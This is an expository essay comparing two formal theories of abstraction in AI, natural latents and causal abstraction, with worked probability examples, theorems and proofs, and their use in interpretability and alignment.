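# Causal abstraction and natural latents as formal theories of abstraction in AI

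## What a theory of abstraction has to explain, and the tools both theories use

An abstraction is a simplified description of a complicated system that keeps a few quantities and drops the rest. Temperature and pressure are abstractions of a gas. A litre of gas holds about 10²² particles, but someone who only wants to reason about temperature and pressure doesn't need a model that tracks each one (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017, *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*). Natural latents and causal abstraction are mathematical theories about when a simplified description is good. John Wentworth and David Lorell developed natural latents to find out when one mind's concepts translate into another's. Causal abstraction grew out of the study of cause and effect, and researchers now use it to test which algorithm a neural network runs.

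According to *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021), the quality of an abstraction depends on the queries people put to it, so brevity alone is not enough. For example, a physicist who models a block on a frictionless plane ignores the plane's atoms. The model can still predict where the block slides, but not how the surface wears. A theory of abstraction still has to specify which queries matter and what counts as a correct answer. In natural latents, the queries are predictions about one part of the world from another, while in causal abstraction they are about what happens when someone changes something.

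Neural networks make the problem pressing. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe that in one sense researchers know every low-level causal fact about a network, since its weights and activation functions account for everything it does. But these facts don't give people an understanding of the principles behind its behaviour. A short algorithm might, and mechanistic interpretability, the field that analyses the internal parts of networks, looks for such algorithms. A theory of abstraction has to distinguish algorithms that faithfully describe the weights from those that are merely plausible.

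*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a network small enough to check by hand. The network performs a task that psychologists give to infants and chimpanzees: given two pairs of objects, decide whether the relation in the first pair (same or different) is also the relation in the second. It has thirteen variables: four inputs (x₁ to x₄), two layers of four hidden units, and an output. The first hidden unit computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and the second computes max(0, x₂ − x₁), so the two units are equal exactly when x₁ = x₂. The next two units do the same for x₃ and x₄. A circuit with three gates describes the same computation more briefly. Its variable B₁ is 1 if the first pair match and 0 otherwise, B₂ does the same for the second pair, and the output C is 1 if B₁ equals B₂.

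The same paper contains an alternative circuit. D₁ is 1 if the first pair match, just like B₁, but D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs and the output copies D₂, so no later variable depends on D₁. The two circuits give the same output for every input, so testing inputs and outputs alone cannot show which circuit describes the network.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) describes a similar difficulty with two agents instead of a network and a circuit. Alice and Bob are Bayesian agents, meaning that they hold probabilities and update them on evidence. They make the same predictions about some part of the world, but their internal variables may have nothing obvious in common. In the example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice treats a series of numbers as rolls of a single biased die, while Bob gets the same predictions from a large, messy neural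 network, so their bets on the next number would not reveal who has which model.

The philosopher W. V. Quine made this problem famous. *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis* (Johannesson, 2022) summarises the thesis he formulated in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (Quine, 1975) as roughly the claim that every scientific theory has a rival that fits the same evidence, contradicts the theory logically, and is not just a rewording of it. Quine left open whether the thesis is true. Wentworth and Lorell need only the weaker claim that models can make the same predictions but differ internally, which is hard to dispute. They are puzzled by how seldom these differences seem to cause trouble. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have picked out the likely referents before they hear it, and researchers find human-recognisable structure in neural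 networks.

The comparison of the two theories covers three questions. Which better explains why different minds share concepts? Which has more empirical traction, meaning that researchers have used it on real systems and could have found it wrong? Can a single theory contain both?

### Probability, entropy and latent variables

A panel has two lamps, X and Y, that change state every second. An observer records them for a long time and finds both lamps on 41% of the time, both off 41%, only X on 9% and only Y on 9%. These four numbers, one for each combination of values, are the joint distribution of X and Y. The lamps are the observables, the variables whose joint distribution Alice and Bob agree on.

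Each lamp is on half the time, and the two lamps match 82% of the time. If they were independent, each of the four combinations would occur 25% of the time, so they would match only 50% of the time. One explanation is a switch hidden behind the panel that jumps at random between two equally likely positions. Each lamp lights with probability 0.9 in the first position and 0.1 in the second, independently of the other lamp. The chance that both are on is then 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41, as observed, and the probabilities of the other three combinations also match.

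The switch is a latent variable, or latent, which is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain observations. The lamps are conditionally independent given the switch's position, so someone who knows the position learns nothing more about Y by looking at X. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. A natural latent must also satisfy a second condition, redundancy, which requires that each observable alone be enough to determine the latent.

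"Enough to determine" needs a measure, since real observations usually leave some doubt. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and the toss of a fair coin has one bit of it. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows X:

H(Y|X) = −Σ P(x, y) log₂ P(y|x)

Before looking at lamp X, the observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about lamp Y. After looking at X, the observer can guess Y correctly with probability 0.82, and the remaining uncertainty, H(Y|X), is 0.68 bits. It would be zero if X determined Y. By the same formula, seeing one lamp leaves 0.47 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the switch's position, so one lamp is a mediocre guide to the switch.

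The other measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives the cost of using a distribution Q when the true distribution is P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

KL divergence is the average number of extra bits per observation needed to record data from P in a code designed for Q. Let P be the true distribution of the lamps and let Q give each combination 25%, as if they were independent. The divergence is then 0.32 bits. This equals 1 − 0.68, the amount that X reveals about Y, because that is exactly the information Q leaves out. Swapping P and Q gives 0.38 bits, so KL divergence is not an ordinary distance. Wentworth and Lorell use it to score how closely a distribution satisfies a condition such as mediation. They also show that the score for "Y is a function of X" reduces to H(Y|X), which lets them state both kinds of error in bits.

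### Causal models and interventions

To predict what would happen if someone opened the panel and rewired a lamp, the observer needs a causal model, because a joint distribution doesn't contain that information. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from the others. The circuit for the matching task is a causal model in which B₁'s mechanism tests whether the first two inputs are equal. A neural network is also a causal model, and its mechanisms consist of weights and activation functions.

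Mechanisms can also include chance. Suppose X turns on at random half the time and a noisy wire runs from X to Y. The mechanism of Y is "take the state of X, unless U = 1, in which case take the opposite", where U is a noise variable that equals 1 with probability 0.18. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) calls a mechanism a structural equation and calls variables like U, whose values come from outside the model, exogenous.

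An intervention changes a causal model by replacing a variable's mechanism, usually with a fixed value, and leaving the other mechanisms alone. Interventions can distinguish the two circuits. When all four inputs are equal, both circuits output 1. Holding B₁ at 0 in the first circuit then flips the output to 0, because B₂ is still 1 and the two no longer agree. Holding D₁ at 0 in the second circuit leaves the output at 1, because the output doesn't depend on D₁.

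The modeller chooses which interventions to allow, and later versions of causal abstraction and disputes over them depend on this choice. Rubenstein and colleagues imagine a room with two light bulbs, where a person can remove a bulb but cannot reach the switch. Their model includes interventions that set a bulb to "off" but none that set it to "on". Beckers and Halpern describe the allowed set more loosely, as the interventions that people care about for one reason or another, for example because they are within someone's control.

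### What observation reveals and what intervention reveals

At least three different panels could produce the lamps' joint distribution of 41%, 9%, 9% and 41%. In the first, X drives Y through the noisy wire. In the second, the wire runs the other way, so Y turns on at random half the time and X copies Y's state with the same 18% chance of an error. The third has the hidden switch and no wire between the lamps. An observer who only watches the lamps couldn't tell the three panels apart, even after years.

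An experimenter can do this quickly by disconnecting X from the panel, powering it from a battery so that it stays on, and counting how often Y is on. She then reconnects X and does the same with Y, counting how often X is on.

| Panel | Chance that Y is on when an observer sees X on | Chance that Y is on when an experimenter forces X on | Chance that X is on when an experimenter forces Y on |
|---|---|---|---|
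| X drives Y | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Y drives X | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| A hidden switch drives both | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In every panel, seeing that X is on is evidence about Y, but forcing X on affects Y only where a wire runs from X to Y. In the other panels, the battery disconnects X from whatever used to set it, and Y behaves as before.

In Rubenstein and colleagues' general formulation, an ordinary statistical model with fixed parameters implies a single joint distribution, whereas a causal model implies a family of them, one for each intervention. Observation samples only the distribution in which nobody intervenes. A table of frequencies for two lamps is too little to narrow down the causal structure, but observation can sometimes do so when there are more variables and assumptions about how they connect. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) use such assumptions in *Unsupervised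 Causal Abstractions Discovery* to learn a high-level causal model from low-level measurements.

Wentworth and Lorell state their conditions entirely in terms of a joint distribution. The arrows in their diagrams show how that distribution factors, not what causes what, so the distribution of the lamps satisfies the diagram with an arrow from X to Y and also the one with the arrow reversed. Causal abstraction instead compares families of distributions, with one distribution for each intervention. It requires, roughly, that intervening on the detailed model and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and applying it to the simple model.

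Total cholesterol is a medical example of a summary that lacks this second kind of agreement. Doctors once treated it as a cause of heart disease, and researchers put patients on diets that raised or lowered it. Some trials found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found that it reduced it. Rubenstein and colleagues attribute the conflict to the variable itself. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart, so two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects on the patient. The total is useful as a measurement, but intervening on it is ambiguous, so no model that contains only the total can predict what a diet will do.

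The same gap exists inside neural networks. Interpretability researchers often train a probe, a small classifier used to predict some piece of information from a network's internal activations. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) construct a network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role. Similarly, the variable D₁ in the rival circuit always records correctly whether the first pair match, but it does not affect the output. This is a strong reason to intervene where possible, as it is in a neural network, whose parts can be measured and manipulated exactly, unlike those of a brain or an economy. Wentworth and Lorell assume less access because the cases they have in mind include human minds and scientific theories that nobody has thought of yet.

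### The researchers and their aims

Wentworth and Lorell want guarantees that agents can translate between their ontologies, the sets of concepts through which they model the world. The agents might be a human and an AI system, or a scientist today and one working under a later theory. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* connects this to AI alignment. It says that people care about friends and trees, which are latents in their own models of the world, and that to pursue human goals, an AI system has to represent the same things. The essay also calls reducing a network to a simpler equivalent circuit the "conceptually easy" version of interpretability, and places most of the value in matching a network's internals to things outside it that humans recognise.

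More people have worked on causal abstraction, and for more purposes. Rubenstein and colleagues asked when two causal models at different levels of detail can describe the same system. Beckers, a philosopher, and Halpern, a computer scientist, asked the same about neurons and beliefs, or single voters and voting blocs. They tightened the earlier definition because it accepted pairs of models that they considered significantly different. Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and their colleagues at Stanford applied the theory to interpretability in the 2021 paper. They test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm by using interchange interventions, which copy part of the network's internal state from its run on one input into its run on another. This work continues at Stanford and the interpretability company Goodfire, the two affiliations listed on *Bucketing the Good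 Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026). These researchers aim to find the algorithm that a network implements, which is close to what the essay on natural latents calls easy. Geiger, Harding and Icard would dispute the essay's division, because they argue that finding the algorithm also helps to establish what the network's internal parts represent.

Causal abstraction is now a standard part of mechanistic interpretability, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists it among the mathematical foundations. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) report that it is used for causal inference, for interpretability and for training AI systems to learn causal variables from raw data, but that it has no unified formalism and there is no consensus on which of several related definitions suits which case.

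## Natural latents: the conditions and the theorems

The switch behind the lamp panel meets only one of the two conditions for a natural latent. The lamps are independent given its position, but seeing only one lamp leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about that position. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent meets both conditions, Bob's latent must determine it, even if Alice knows almost nothing about how Bob's model works internally.

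### Mediation and redundancy

Take two observables, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is a mediator between them if they are independent given each of its values:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ)

The bias of a die, for example, mediates between two rolls, just as the switch does between the lamps.

A latent is redundant over X₁ and X₂ if either observable alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. If the observables are small patches of a picture of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour is redundant because any one patch determines it.

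Each condition is easy to meet alone. A constant is always redundant, since its value is known without any observation, and a latent that records both observables in full is always a mediator. To meet both conditions, a natural latent has to include everything the observables share and only what can be learned from either one alone.

Real latents rarely manage this exactly, so each condition has an error in bits. Mediation holds to within ε if

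D( P(X₁, X₂, Λ) ‖ P(Λ) P(X₁|Λ) P(X₂|Λ) ) ≤ ε

With two observables, this divergence equals the conditional mutual information I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the average number of bits that someone who already knows Λ learns about X₂ from X₁. Redundancy holds to within ε if H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for each observable.

Wentworth and Lorell write the mediation condition as the diagram X₁ ← Λ → X₂ and the redundancy condition as Λ ← Xᵢ → Λ. The arrows represent factorisations, not causes, and some may be unnecessary. For example, X₁, X₂ and Λ satisfy the mediation diagram even if they are all independent of one another. A natural latent therefore doesn't have to cause the observables; it can be a summary calculated from them afterwards.

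### A mediator determines every redundant variable

The central theorem concerns two latents, Λ and Λ′, over the same observables. If Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ′ is a function of Λ.

The proof is short in the exact case. For any fixed value of Λ, the observables are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Both equal Λ′, so they always equal each other, which is possible for independent variables only if they are constant. Each value of Λ therefore allows only one value of Λ′. Wentworth and Lorell compare Λ to a pipe between the observables, since information present at both ends must have gone through it.

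For the approximate case, let ε_med be the mediation error of Λ, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be the redundancy errors H(Λ′|X₁) and H(Λ′|X₂). The published proof works with diagrams, but *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a short commentary on the paper, shows that standard inequalities about entropy are enough. One derivation of this kind runs:

H(Λ′|Λ) = H(Λ′|Λ, X₁) + I(Λ′; X₁|Λ)

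≤ H(Λ′|X₁) + I(Λ′, X₂; X₁|Λ)

= H(Λ′|X₁) + I(X₂; X₁|Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁|Λ, X₂)

≤ ε₁ + ε_med + ε₂

The first line splits the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once Λ is known into a part that knowing X₁ would remove and a part that it wouldn't. The second line holds because no longer conditioning on Λ cannot reduce the uncertainty about Λ′, and because Λ′ and X₂ together give at least as much information about X₁ as Λ′ alone. The third line splits the joint information into two terms. Its last term is at most H(Λ′|X₂), since the information gained about Λ′ cannot exceed the uncertainty that remains about it.

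The diagrammatic proof gives the same total error. It starts with X₁ ← Λ → X₂, attaches a copy of Λ′ to each observable, which adds the redundancy error for that observable, and then erases the observables. This leaves Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′, the diagram for "Λ determines Λ′".

We can check the theorem on the lamps. Let Λ be the switch and Λ′ be the state of lamp X. Lamp X determines its own state, so ε₁ is zero, and lamp Y leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty about lamp X, so ε₂ is 0.68. The theorem therefore limits the uncertainty about lamp X given the switch to 0.68 bits, and the actual uncertainty is 0.47 bits.

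A natural latent is the smallest mediator because it is redundant, and every other mediator therefore determines it. It is also the largest redundant variable, since as a mediator it determines all the others. For two separate chunks of gas at equilibrium, the full history of every molecule between the chunks is a mediator that contains far more information than the temperature. Whether the gas is above 50 °C is a redundant variable that contains less. The natural latent lies between these two, and Wentworth and Lorell identify it as the pressure and temperature together, or as the temperature alone if the container is fixed.

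If two latents over the same observables are both natural, each determines the other, so they differ only in the labels of their values. In the approximate case, the uncertainty that remains about one latent given the other is at most a few times the approximation error.

### The translation theorem

Let Alice's latent be Λᴬ and Bob's Λᴮ. Alice wants a guarantee that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, whichever latent Bob happens to use. The theorem makes three assumptions:

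- Alice and Bob assign the same joint distribution to X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else.
- They divide what they observe into the same two parts.
- Each agent's latent is a mediator between those parts, so that it explains all of the dependence between them.

Under these assumptions, Alice has her guarantee if and only if Λᴬ is a natural latent.

The "if" half applies the theorem about mediators again. Bob's latent is a mediator and Alice's is redundant, so Bob's determines hers. H(Λᴬ|Λᴮ) is defined only if there is a joint distribution over both agents' latents, and neither agent's model specifies one. Any joint distribution that fits both models will do, because each error in the bound involves the observables and only one of the latents. For readers who still object to assuming such a distribution, *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* suggests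 running the same derivation on particular data, with Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces the data) in place of entropy.

The "only if" half holds because Alice's guarantee covers every mediator Bob could choose, including X₁ itself. X₁ is a mediator because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. Λᴬ must therefore be a function of X₁, and by the same argument it must be a function of X₂. This is the redundancy condition. Since Λᴬ is also a mediator by assumption, it is natural. The same argument works with errors. If H(Λᴬ|Λᴮ) is at most ε for every Λᴮ Bob could choose, then H(Λᴬ|X₁) and H(Λᴬ|X₂) are also at most ε.

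The "if" half deserves more weight than the "only if" half because it assumes nothing about how Bob learns or what his model is made of. The "only if" half depends on the possibility that Bob memorises one of his observations and treats it as a latent. If Alice knew that Bob had limited memory, for example, a weaker condition might be enough, so Wentworth and Lorell claim necessity only "absent further constraints".

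The theorem also guarantees only that a function exists. Bob's latent could encode Alice's in a form that takes enormous effort to extract. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to do the hard work of matching words to latents.

The assumption of an agreed division is easy to overlook, but it matters because different divisions can have different natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the two parts as separate in space or time, though the mathematics allows any division. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong listed this assumption among the limitations of their original account, since the theory doesn't explain how an agent should pick out the observables from a general stream of data.

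### Coins and dice

Wentworth and Lorell work through a numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which for a coin is whichever side came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The two batches are the observables. The bias is a mediator with no error, because the flips are independent given the bias. The majority in the first batch is nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it exactly and the second batch usually has the same majority unless the coin is close to fair. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so about 6% of the possible coins are close enough to ½ to leave the majority in real doubt, with up to one bit of uncertainty. This suggests an average error of around 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives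 0.058.

Wentworth and Lorell count this error twice, once for each batch, and conclude that the bias determines Carol's majority to within about 0.12 bits. They leave the proof of a tighter bound, 0.058 bits, as an exercise. That bound follows from the inequality above because the first batch has an error of zero. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the tighter bound is still somewhat loose.

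Carol's majority is not a natural latent, however, because it fails mediation. The two batches have about 3.9 bits of information in common, and the majority accounts for only 0.9 of them. Someone who knows only that the first batch was mostly heads could predict the second much better by learning whether the first was 52% heads or 95%.

The bias accounts for everything the batches share, but a thousand flips determine only the first few of its unlimited decimal places. For a die with two batches of 1,000 rolls, *Approximately deterministic natural latents* therefore takes the bias only "to reasonable precision". Choosing that precision involves a trade-off, because finer rounding leaves less unexplained dependence between the batches but makes the rounded value harder to determine from either batch alone.

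Another tempting choice, the exact frequency of each face over all the rolls, satisfies neither condition. Given the exact frequencies, the rolls are dependent, because anyone who also knows all but one of them can work out the missing roll by counting. The last roll also adds a lot to what the others reveal about the frequencies. According to Wentworth and Lorell, the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to be of this kind.

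How the rolls are divided into observables also matters. If each of 1,000 die rolls is a separate observable, strict redundancy fails, because it requires each observable alone to determine the latent, and one roll reveals very little about the bias. A weaker version requires only that any 999 rolls together determine the latent. The rolls nearly satisfy this condition, but the proven error bound then grows with the number of observables. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as the other.

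Carol's 2,000 flips show how much this can help. Let the latent be whether the coin favours heads.

| How Carol divides 2,000 flips | Uncertainty about which side the coin favours | Sum of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Single flips, each on its own | 0.81 bits per flip | about 1,600 bits |
| Single flips, leaving out one at a time | 0.03 bits per omitted flip | about 58 bits |
| Two batches of 1,000 | 0.04 bits per batch | about 0.08 bits |

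The latent has only one bit of entropy, so a bound of 58 bits is useless, while a bound of 0.08 bits leaves almost no uncertainty about it.

### When natural latents exist

Many distributions have no natural latent. In the exact case, redundancy requires some feature of one observable to equal some feature of the other, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), with probability 1. Mediation then requires the observables to be independent given the value of that feature. An exact natural latent exists if and only if such a deterministic constraint accounts for all of the dependence between the observables.

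One can picture this as a table of the joint distribution, with a row for each value of X₁ and a column for each value of X₂. With a suitable ordering, the nonzero entries form blocks that share no rows or columns. The natural latent is the label of the block, and X₁ and X₂ are independent within each block.

The conditions for an exact natural latent are demanding, and the two lamps don't meet them. All four combinations of on and off occur, so the only features of one lamp that always match a feature of the other are those that never vary, and a constant can't explain the correlation between the lamps. Whenever every combination of values has some probability, an exact natural latent exists only if the observables are independent, in which case a constant will do. Two flips of a coin of unknown bias don't even have a good approximate natural latent, because one flip reveals too little about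 the bias.

Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect interesting natural latents to be approximate. In their main physical example, measuring a small chunk of gas that still contains a great many molecules gives a very precise estimate of the temperature. The constraint is that any other chunk would give nearly the same estimate. Chaotic motion scrambles the remaining detail, so chunks that are not too close together should be almost independent given the temperature.

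Another example is a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. If a fly is in one of two closed rooms, then after an hour its position within the room no longer depends on where it started, but it is still in the same room. So the room is a natural latent between the fly's position now and its position an hour from now. Wentworth and Lorell generalize this to any chain whose state, over some length of time, divides into a part that almost certainly stays the same and a part that becomes independent of its starting value. They present both examples as intuitions and don't calculate errors for either.

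### Latents that include noise

In earlier versions of the theory, Wentworth and Lorell used a weaker form of redundancy, which requires only that someone who has seen one observable learn nothing more about the latent from the other. The errors are I(Λ; X₁|X₂) and I(Λ; X₂|X₁). A latent that satisfies both this condition and mediation is a stochastic natural latent. The rest of this section uses the stricter, deterministic kind, in which each observable determines the latent.

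A reader of Wentworth and Lorell (2025), *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, offered an everyday example. On a cold morning, a mirror fogs up and a person gets goosebumps. Someone who sees the mirror may learn nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin, but still doesn't know the temperature. In that case, the temperature is a stochastic natural latent. The deterministic one is whether it is cold enough for fog, provided goosebumps start at about the same temperature.

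The weaker condition allows a latent to include irrelevant information. For a coin, the bias is a stochastic natural latent, but so is the bias together with the rainfall in Honolulu on some future date. Bob cannot work out the rainfall from his own model, so Alice can guarantee only that her latent is what *Minimal motivation of natural latents* calls a stochastic function of his, meaning that Bob's latent determines the probabilities of her latent's values but not which value is correct. The March 2025 version of the paper offered only this guarantee, and Wentworth and Lorell later described the resulting caveat as "ugly and confusing".

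They wanted to show that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with comparable error, so requiring determinism would lose no generality. In the exact case this is easy, because the block label is always available. In August 2025 they announced a proof for the approximate case, with an error at most nine times as large, and rewrote their paper around deterministic latents. Harwood and Gillen (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, describe finding a fatal flaw after about 20 hours working through the proof. A supporting lemma relied on an approximation that fails when the probabilities become very small. The theorems about translation don't depend on the lemma, but for a year nobody knew how much generality the paper had lost by requiring determinism.

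Lorell (2026) supplies a valid replacement in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. He spent about a month using language models to construct a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem covers any two observables with finitely many values. A latent's total error is the sum of one mediation error and two redundancy errors. For any stochastic latent, there is a deterministic one whose total error is at most C times as large, where C is the same for every distribution. Lorell's proof gives C = 1,771. By late August 2026, contributors had lowered this to 96, and one of them had shown that C must be at least 1.948. Lorell expects the true value to be about 2.

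With a constant this large, the theorem's bound is too loose to be useful for Carol's coin. For someone who has seen one batch, the other batch doubles the data and halves the variance of the estimated bias, which adds about half a bit of information about the bias, however long the batches are. The bias therefore has a total stochastic error of about 1 bit, and the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits. But a latent that always takes the same value, and so explains nothing, has a total error of only 3.9 bits, the information that the batches share. The theorem would constrain this example only if C were below 3.9.

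Lorell didn't publish the argument in prose because he considers it unreadable, so the proof gives little insight into why the theorem is true. There is better reason to trust that the proof is correct, since one commenter had formalised the conjecture independently, without AI, and confirmed that the proof establishes that version too. Another commenter has since posted Lean proofs for any number of observables, with a bound that depends on that number.

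The theorem also limits only the sum of the errors. A commenter hoped for a version that would keep the mediation error from rising at all, and another replied with a counterexample written by Claude Opus 5. It uses two variables related in the same way as the lamps, and a latent that records the state of lamp X 1% of the time, at random, and is otherwise blank. The latent's mediation error is slightly below the 0.32 bits that the lamps share, and its total redundancy error is 0.0068 bits. A constant can't replace it because a constant's mediation error is slightly higher. Every other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.68 bits, which is 100 times as large. This ratio grows without limit as the original latent records the lamp less often.

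### Agents who almost agree

The translation theorem holds under small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it requires Alice and Bob to agree exactly on the probabilities of the observables. This is a serious gap because no two people, let alone a person and an AI system, assign exactly the same probabilities to everything they both observe.

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, prove that two agents' natural latents need not contain nearly the same information, even if the agents' distributions are close in KL divergence. Their counterexample is a communication channel that takes in a message X₁ of a million random bits and outputs X₂. Alice is almost certain that the channel works perfectly, and assigns probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to its being broken, in which case X₂ is independent noise. Bob has these two probabilities reversed.

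The divergence between Alice's and Bob's distributions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is small compared with the million-bit message. Alice can read the message at either end, so the message is a natural latent for her. For Bob, the two ends are unrelated, so the natural latent is empty. Each latent has errors of about a billionth of a bit under the corresponding distribution, but Alice's contains a million bits about the observables and Bob's contains none.

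More generally, if the message has n bits and the unlikely case has probability 2⁻ᵐ, the divergence is about m bits, the errors are about n/2ᵐ, and the latents differ by n bits. When m is twice the base-2 logarithm of n, the errors shrink towards zero as n grows, but the difference between the latents becomes exponentially larger than the divergence, so no bound of the kind Wentworth and Lorell wanted can hold.

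It is less clear how much the counterexample matters in practice. Alice and Bob differ by only 50 bits, but they make opposite predictions about the next message, and a single transmission would show them both which prediction is right. Some readers replied that agents with such different expectations ought to have different concepts, and that people with similar experience are unlikely to disagree in this way. That seems right for things both agents have observed many times, but it is less reassuring for rare or novel situations, where neither agent has the evidence that would lead them to agree.

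Wentworth and Lorell also have a partial fix, which constructs a particular natural latent by resampling, meaning that it draws a fresh value of each observable from its distribution given the others. In the channel example, the resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in content, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the observables. The result has a general version, but its authors call the bound mediocre because it grows with the number of variables.

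*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* shows that if a latent remains approximately natural over a mixture of several distributions when the mixture's weights change, then it is approximately natural over each of them. Alice can use this condition to test a latent when she is unsure which of several models Bob holds, but neither of her candidate latents for the channel would pass.

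A reader of the post on tiny mixtures doubted that KL divergence is the right measure of closeness. The reader argued that people want abstractions so that they can control the world as well as predict it, so the distance between two agents' models should depend on what those models predict under interventions.

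## Causal abstraction: exact and approximate maps between causal models

Total cholesterol fails as a causal variable because setting it to a given value has no single effect on the risk of heart disease. Suppose that, in convenient units, the risk is LDL minus HDL. A diet that sets LDL to 5 and HDL to 1 produces a total of 6 and a risk of 4. A diet that sets both to 3 also produces a total of 6, but the risk is 0.

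The same arithmetic shows how trials can conflict. If every diet in a trial leaves HDL at 1, the risk is the total minus 2, so a higher total looks harmful. If every diet leaves LDL at 3, the risk is 6 minus the total, so a higher total looks protective. Causal abstraction provides a general test for such failures in any pair of causal models.

### Exact transformations

Let M be a detailed model and M* a simpler one. The test needs two maps. The state map τ turns each state of M (a value for every variable) into a state of M*. The intervention map ω turns interventions on M into interventions on M*. The intervention map must preserve order, meaning that if intervention B does everything intervention A does and also fixes further variables, then ω(B) must include everything in ω(A).

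Write Solve(M under I) for the state that M reaches after the intervention I. Then M* is an exact transformation of M if

τ(Solve(M under I)) = Solve(M* under ω(I))

for every intervention I that ω covers. On the left, the intervention comes before the translation, and on the right it comes after. If the models include chance, the two sides are probability distributions instead of single states.

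For cholesterol, τ replaces LDL and HDL with their sum and leaves the risk unchanged. Both diets translate to "set the total to 6". The left side of the equation gives a total of 6 for both diets, with a risk of 4 for the first and 0 for the second. The right side is the same for both, so the equation must fail for at least one of them.

Sums and averages do work in some systems. Beckers and Halpern discuss an example from Rubenstein and colleagues, who introduced exact transformations. In the example, n causes influence m effects, and each effect is a weighted sum of the causes plus noise. A model with only the average cause and the average effect is an exact transformation of this system if every cause has the same total weight, a, across all the effects. The average effect is then a·n/m times the average cause, plus noise. Cholesterol violates the condition because LDL has a weight of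 1 and HDL a weight of −1.

### Why Beckers and Halpern wanted a stricter definition

The equation constrains the simple model only in situations that can occur and under interventions that the modeller allows. Suppose a lamp lights when its switch is on and the mains has power. If the detailed model gives a power cut zero probability, a simple model in which the lamp is lit exactly when the switch is on is an exact transformation of it. Beckers and Halpern objected that a convenient choice of probabilities can hide real differences between models. They proposed a uniform transformation, which requires that for every distribution over the detailed model's exogenous variables, there is a distribution for the simple model that makes the equation true. The simple lamp model fails this test because no distribution over its switch can make the lamp go dark while someone holds the switch on.

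Beckers and Halpern's starkest example involves two unrelated models, say one of a kettle and one of an election. Neither model allows interventions, and each has a single state that occurs with probability 1. If τ sends every state of the kettle to the election result that occurs, the equation holds. A similar map works in the other direction, so each model is an exact transformation of the other. Uniform transformations seem to allow this case, although Beckers and Halpern write that they exclude it. Since τ sends every kettle state to the same result, the modeller can match any distribution over those states by choosing a distribution for the election in which only that result occurs. A later condition, that τ must reach every state of the simple model, does exclude this map.

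Uniform transformations also leave too much freedom in the choice of ω. Suppose there are two panels, each with lamps X and Y. In the first, Y copies X through a wire, and an experimenter can set X but not Y. In the second, the lamps are not connected, and she can only set both at once, to the same state. Let τ leave every state unchanged, and let ω map "set X to on" to "set both lamps to on". The equation then holds in both directions for every distribution, even though only the first panel has a wire.

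Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ. An intervention on the detailed model leaves a set of states possible, and it corresponds to an intervention on the simple model only if τ maps that set to exactly the states the simple intervention leaves possible. When τ is the identity, "set X to on" can correspond only to "set X to on", so the two panels no longer count as abstractions of each other.

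In their voting example, 99 voters belong to three groups of 33, and the simple model records only how many people in each group vote yes. Setting all the votes in one group corresponds to setting that group's total. Making one person vote yes still allows that group's total to be anything from 1 to 33. No intervention on the total matches this, so the derived map doesn't cover it.

Beckers and Halpern call the simple model a τ-abstraction if ω is derived from τ and τ reaches every high-level state. A strong τ-abstraction also requires that every intervention on the simple model has a counterpart in the detailed one, and that the equation holds for all the low-level interventions that the derived map covers. Some sensible simplifications do not meet these additional requirements.

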